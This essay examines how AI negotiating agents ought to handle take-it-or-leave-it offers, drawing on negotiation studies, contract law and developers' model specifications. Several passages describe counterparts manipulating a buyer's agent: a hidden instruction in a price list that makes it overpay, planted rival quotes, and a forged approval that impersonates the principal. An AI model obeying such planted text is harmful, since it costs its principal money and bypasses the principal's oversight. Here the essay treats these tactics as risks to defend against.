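Until someone runs such an experiment, the best evidence suggests that capable agents give in too easily. They rarely accept a deal that is worse than no deal, but they close nearly every worthwhile deal and often get much less of the surplus than they could. Deadlock is mainly a problem for weaker models and for agents told to be forceful. This evidence comes from bargaining in which both sides could change their offers, so it is weaker for final offers. The newest models in these studies, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are also no longer the strongest available.

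In Liang and Xu's results, agents settled closer to an even split than theory predicted, even when one side was much stronger. The prompt told both sides how quickly delay would reduce each side's profit. When delay hurt the buyer much more, the buyer got 40% of the surplus, compared with a predicted share of about 13%. When delay hurt the seller much more, the buyer got 71%, compared with a predicted 91%. This helps the weaker side, but only because the stronger side's agent settles for less than it could get, which a provider's lock would prevent.

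These patience settings accounted for 90% of the variation in the buyer's share that the experiment's main factors explained, but those factors together explained only about 15% of the total. Both agents knew both settings, so the result doesn't show what a principal could achieve by privately telling its agent to be patient.

The split also depended on the model. When each developer's models negotiated with copies of themselves, buyers averaged 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen. Qwen3-Max, a flagship model, kept only 27% of the surplus as a seller against the other two developers' flagships. A provider that knows which model the company uses could therefore guess fairly well how hard to press.

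Detailed instructions can make an agent firmer without getting it better deals. Cosentino and colleagues tested agents that knew each other's priorities and required them to name something they wanted in return before each offer. The share of talks that failed rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals became no more efficient.

Splitting the decision into steps may work better than adding more instructions. Oesterheld and colleagues wanted models to treat a threat to burn money, which would do the user no harm, exactly as they would treat a harmful threat. Models given one long prompt did this poorly. The researchers got much better results by having the model first detect such a threat, then translate it into the harmful version, and then respond to that version without seeing the original.

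Randomised acceptance could divide the work in a similar way. The model would estimate the provider's costs and the surplus. Ordinary software would then calculate the chance of accepting, draw the random number and send the answer, so the model couldn't override the draw.

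## Criteria an AI agent could apply

Software can make an agent stick to a policy, but someone still has to choose the policy and decide how much the agent may do alone. How much it may do alone depends partly on when the agent's answer commits its principal.

### When the agent's answer binds its principal

In the United States, the main statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted it. Under section 14, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* is one enacted version.

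The Act treats the agent as a tool, and the intention to make a contract comes from setting up and using that tool. So a company that sends an agent to buy translations can't escape a price of 48 just because no employee looked at it. The Act lets a person who makes a mistake while dealing with the other side's software cancel in some circumstances. A company whose own software made the mistake has no such right under the Act and has to rely on its contract or the general law of mistake.

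The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and published it with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, Article 7 of the Model Law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. The Model Law has no legal force until a country enacts it. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a newer text meant to help Commonwealth countries do so.

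Under Article 8, which countries may leave out, the other side can't rely on an agent's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. The company would have a good argument under this article if the provider hid an instruction in its price list that made the company's agent pay 90 for work worth 50. The argument would be poor if the agent had accepted 48 too quickly, since many agents do that. A private instruction never to pay more than 45 might not help, because the provider had no way of knowing about it. The company should put such a limit in the software that sends the acceptance.

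Under Article 10, using an automated system doesn't excuse breaking the law, and UNCITRAL's guide applies this to breaches of contract too. A supplier whose locked program withholds goods is therefore in the same legal position as one whose manager withholds them.

### What the agent owes, and to whom

A human purchasing agent owes the principal loyalty, reasonable care, obedience to lawful instructions, and any information that matters to the job. Software can't owe legal duties, but a principal would reasonably expect the same things from it. The duty to inform is easy to overlook, but an agent that turns down a deal worth 2 should report that it did so and why. Otherwise the principal will never learn how much value the policy gives up.

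On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version of its rules for how its models should behave, which has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that developers and users direct the model's work within limits OpenAI sets, and that care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. A negotiating counterpart is one of those affected, but it has no authority to instruct the model. Honesty probably rules out inventing a rival offer, though an agent can still keep its principal's limit to itself.

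Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, describes other parts of the new version that are relevant to take-it-or-leave-it offers. Manipulation by third parties is now a separate category of risk, whereas OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) mentioned it as one way a model could come to pursue the wrong goal. The model should check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection, and should warn them about a bad choice without overruling them. It also may not get around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly, so an agent with a limit of 45 shouldn't agree to 45 plus a "setup fee" of 3.

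*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's final authority on how its Claude models should behave, lists Claude's principals as Anthropic, the businesses that build on its models, and users. Being helpful mainly means helping these principals, though Claude should also give weight to other people's interests. A Claude agent buying for the company should therefore treat the provider decently but not bargain on its behalf.

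Both developers warn that their models may fall short of these aims. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against the developers' own rules and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. The tests OpenAI has published cover only text conversations, and it measures agents' behavior in internal tests. A company should therefore test how its agent handles final offers before trusting it with a real one.

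### Eight questions, in order

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, suggest that training models to be agreeable may lead them to concede too early. A fixed set of questions leaves less room for that tendency:

1. Does the deal beat the principal's best alternative?
2. Does the counterpart make the same offer to everyone?
3. Would it do what it threatens if nobody could be moved by the threat?
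4. Does the demand exploit an existing duty or an earlier wrong?
5. Does the principal have a real alternative to giving in?
6. Will the answer affect later demands?
7. Can the agent accept under protest?
8. Should it ask its principal?

**The principal's alternative.** If the deal is worse than the principal's alternative, the agent should normally refuse. For example, it can turn down a price of 52 for work worth 50 without considering deterrence. To identify the alternative, the agent can collect rival quotes and ask what the principal would do without the work. Software can then compare the offer with the alternative. Albayaydh and Zhao place a program between the two agents that checks each message against the rules of the negotiation before delivering it. In trials with two models, this made the results less variable.

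The check depends on the figure for "no deal", which a counterpart can distort by planting quotes from firms it controls, setting a deadline too short for the agent to ask anyone else, or making threats. Suppose the provider wants 48 for work worth only 30, and will otherwise shut down the company's website at a cost of 40. Paying would lose the company 18, which is better than losing 40 but worse than losing nothing, as it would if the provider left it alone. The agent should record both comparisons, because it needs to apply the later questions to a deal that looks good only next to the threatened harm.

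An agent can check whether the provider charges every customer the same price. If it does, one refusal is unlikely to change the price, and the agent can usually accept the best offer on the market. Published price lists and old copies of the provider's website are useful evidence of a uniform price. A contract term promising a refund if any similar customer pays less is better evidence, because a provider that lied would owe the refund.

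A provider can fake a posted price by publishing a figure that hardly anyone pays and discounting it privately. It can also recognise the buyer's agent and show it a different page. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, a standard for messages between agents, now supports signed "agent cards" that make impersonation harder. A signature helps prove who sent a quote, but it doesn't show what the provider quoted to other buyers.

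**The agent should ask what would happen without the threat**, which is Elhauge's test for contrived threats. It should look at what the counterpart would gain by walking away, when the counterpart bound itself, and what it knew at the time. UNCITRAL considered a rule on how to establish the intention behind an automated action. One suggestion was to look at the system's design and the circumstances in which someone put it into operation, but the drafters left the matter to judges. An agent can use the same evidence. For example, a price lock created the day after the provider tested the buyer's model looks much more contrived than one that is two years old.

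Dates can mislead, though, because a provider could file sealed commitments to 44, 46 and 48 in advance and later open only the one that suits it. It could also make its costs look higher by buying from a sister company at an inflated price. An auditor who can see both companies' accounts would be more reliable than documents the provider selects.

**An existing duty or an earlier wrong.** The law is much more likely to help if the counterpart already owes what it is now selling, or has misled the principal into dropping other options. The principal often has the best evidence of this in its own contracts, messages and delivery records. The counterpart may claim that the principal broke the contract first, or point to a surcharge clause in its standard terms. It may also give assurances by phone to avoid leaving a record, so the agent can ask for written confirmation before relying on one.

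**A real alternative.** The agent should estimate how badly refusing the offer would hurt the principal. It should check for other suppliers, ask whether the principal could wait, and raise the question of whether a lawyer could get an urgent court order. Counterparts can remove alternatives by signing rivals to exclusive contracts. They can also create a sham alternative, such as a cheaper "standard service" that would arrive a month too late, so that they can later say the buyer had a choice. Asking for a firm delivery date usually exposes this.

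**Later demands.** Refusing an offer can influence later ones only if the counterpart notices refusals, can change its terms and expects to deal again with this principal or others like it. Suppose the company turns down 48, losing 2, in the hope of paying 45 on later orders and saving 3 on each. With ten more orders to come, refusing is worthwhile on average if the chance of getting the lower price is above about 7%. With only one, the chance would have to be above about 67%. A provider may discourage refusals by claiming that nobody can alter its code, but an agent may be able to test that claim by checking the version history for recent changes.

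**Accepting under protest** makes sense when the pressure was probably improper and a court could order the money returned. A protest against an ordinary high price achieves nothing. The counterpart might contract through an empty shell, so the agent should check that it is a real company with assets, in a country whose courts the principal can use. The counterpart might also include a clause in which the buyer confirms that it agreed freely. If the counterpart's form has no space for an objection, the agent can send one separately.

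An agent should ask its principal when a decision exceeds its authority, could do permanent harm, or would mean rejecting a good deal to influence future offers. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes the company's always-on personal agents. Users decide what an agent may do on its own and can add custom rules, and the system makes a separate check before the agent acts.

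A counterpart can try to stop the agent from asking its principal for approval by making an offer that expires in a minute, or it can impersonate the principal and send a false approval. The agent should accept approval only through the principal's own channel. For offers that leave no time to ask, the principal should set the default answer in advance.

### Four cases

Suppose a company wants 20 licences for a design program, and the developer offers everyone the same price and terms. If the licence is better than the alternatives, even with the drawbacks of its clauses, the agent should buy it. Refusing on principle would only leave the company without the program. The greater risk comes at renewal, when the company has stored years of work in the program and the developer can raise the price. The law is unlikely to help, because the developer will usually have no duty to renew at the old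 price. Before the first purchase, the agent should look for a cap on renewal prices or a way to export the files.

*A surcharge after a real cost rise.* The machine from the earlier example, sold for 100, now costs the supplier 130 to deliver, and the supplier wants to charge 120. The last column of the table is for the next case.

| Outcome | Buyer's gain | Supplier's gain | Supplier's gain with a penalty of 12 |
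|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery at 100 | 50 | −30 | −42 |
| Breach | 20 | −20 | −20 |
| Delivery at 112 | 38 | −18 | −30 |
| Delivery at 120 | 30 | −10 | −10 |

The supplier owes delivery at 100, but would break the contract even if it couldn't make threats. The agent should check the cost rise against invoices and public price indexes, then offer slightly more than the supplier's minimum of 110. A price of 112, for example, would leave both sides better off than a breach. If the agent can't check in time, it could agree to 120 on condition that an auditor sets the final figure.

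A buyer that has agreed to a fair adjustment should honor it rather than sue to recover the extra payment, because a supplier that expected a lawsuit would break the contract instead.

*The same surcharge backed by a self-imposed penalty.* The supplier's costs have still risen to 130, but it has now posted a bond of 12 that it loses if it delivers for less than 120. It would now reject an offer of 112, because accepting would lose it 30 (18 on the delivery plus the bond of 12) and breaking the contract would lose it only 20. The cost rise explains a price of 110, and the last 10 depends only on the penalty.

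The agent should first find out who asked for the bond and when. A bank may have required a minimum price long before costs rose, in which case the supplier didn't post the bond to squeeze this buyer. If the supplier created it the day before making the demand, the buyer is still better off paying 120 than facing a breach, so the agent should accept, object in writing to only the last 10, and tell its principal at once. If the supplier had to repay 10, it would lose 20 in total, the same as in a breach, so it still has a reason to deliver as long as it thinks the claim might fail. An objection to the whole 20 could drive it away.

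A new counterpart, a translation provider, demands 80% of the surplus. It publishes a program that sets its price at 40 plus 80% of whatever the work is worth to the customer above 40. A company that values the work at 50 pays 48, and one that values it at 70 pays 64. This isn't a posted price, because the same code charges customers different prices.

The program's price also depends on its estimate of what the deal is worth to the customer. If it estimated 45 for the first company, it would ask for only 44. The agent should therefore read the code to see what information the program uses, and avoid disclosing the company's budget without giving a false figure. This may save the company more than any policy of refusing offers.

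If the price is still 48, the company has no reason to protest based on an existing duty or earlier wrong. For a single purchase, the agent should accept unless its principal has chosen otherwise. A company that buys every month has more reason to refuse, or to accept with a probability just below five in eight. It also has a good chance of influencing a new provider, which has few customers and can still edit its code. The agent should tell the provider's staff that it would have paid 45, because their program may record lost sales without the reasons for them.

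### Refusing for someone else's benefit

Turning down a price of 48 costs a company 2. If the company never buys again, any later price cut helps only other customers, so refusing is hard to reconcile with an agent's duty to its principal.

The developers' rules mostly favour accepting such offers. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that training models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society would mean judging morality on a very broad scale. An agent that gives up one user's deal to discipline a provider for everyone else's benefit comes close to making that kind of judgment. It also can't simply assume that the user would agree. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, the new Model Spec warns against treating a prediction of what users might decide as a decision they have already made.

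A policy of refusal can also help a company that never buys again. A provider that tests the model before quoting may ask for 45 if it finds that the model refuses 48. The company would want its agent to accept a demand for 48 once it arrived, but before then it would have wanted the agent to be known for refusing. The policy hurts this company only if the provider ignores it or learns about it too late.

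A model that serves many principals is also a repeat player, even if each principal buys only once. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same model to buy from this provider, which lowers its price to 45 after 50 refusals. Those 50 companies lose 2 each, or 100 in total, while the other 950 gain 3 each, or 2,850 in total. The policy of refusing raises the average company's gain as long as the provider lowers its price before 600 refusals. A company that didn't know whether it would be among the first 50 would have good reason to agree to this policy.

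Mowshowitz reports in *Claude's Constitutional Structure* that Claude endorses functional decision theory when asked. This theory is a version of the logical decision theory that Yudkowsky uses to justify refusal. An agent following it chooses as if it were setting the answer for every system that runs the same decision procedure. But the theory doesn't determine whose gains the agent should count. An agent loyal only to this company would refuse only if a policy of refusing could have improved the company's own offer.

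The average also doesn't show how losses differ between firms. A small firm that needs its translation tomorrow may lose far more than 2, while a large one can wait. The provider may never give way, and a model's reputation may not last beyond its next update. Competition authorities might also object if rival companies all refused a supplier because one developer had told their agents to.

Loyalty to the current principal is therefore the better default, but the principal should be able to change it. After seeing the likely cost, a company could set up its agent to reject profitable deals that leave it less than a certain share. A developer or marketplace could also compensate companies for deals their agents refuse. In the example, a charge of about 0.11 to each of the 950 companies that pay less would cover the losses of the other 50. The scheme would need a way to check those losses,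 since companies would be tempted to exaggerate them, and someone would have to advance the money until the price fell.

Voluntary participation weakens the deterrent, because the provider can profit from companies that always accept. It would still be fairer than sacrificing a principal's deal without telling them.

### When nobody can undo the deal

If a court would make a supplier repay an improper surcharge, the agent can accept under protest now and sue later, without rewarding the tactic. This works less well the more it costs to sue. With a 60% chance of recovering a surcharge of 15 and legal costs of 5, the claim is worth 4 on average. With legal costs of 10, suing would lose 1 on average, and a supplier that knew this could ignore the protest.

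Smart contracts make it harder to recover money without changing the law much. Under the UNCITRAL model law, a contract written in computer code can be valid, but other rules, such as those against unconscionable practices, still apply. A court could order a seller to return money that the code can't send back, but the order is little use if the seller is anonymous or has no assets within the court's reach.

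In such cases, accepting under protest is hardly different from accepting, and refusal may be the only deterrent left. The agent should reduce the maximum it will pay without asking, and limit the possible loss from a mistake. For example, it could pay in stages as the translation arrives, or have an intermediary hold the money until the company has checked the work.

Refusal can also have irreversible consequences. If the provider threatens to delete the company's only copy of its website, the agent should try to make a backup before answering. With a backup, the deletion may cause only a day's disruption, so the agent can refuse. If it can't make one, even a small chance that the provider will follow through may outweigh any benefit from deterring later threats, and the principal should decide.
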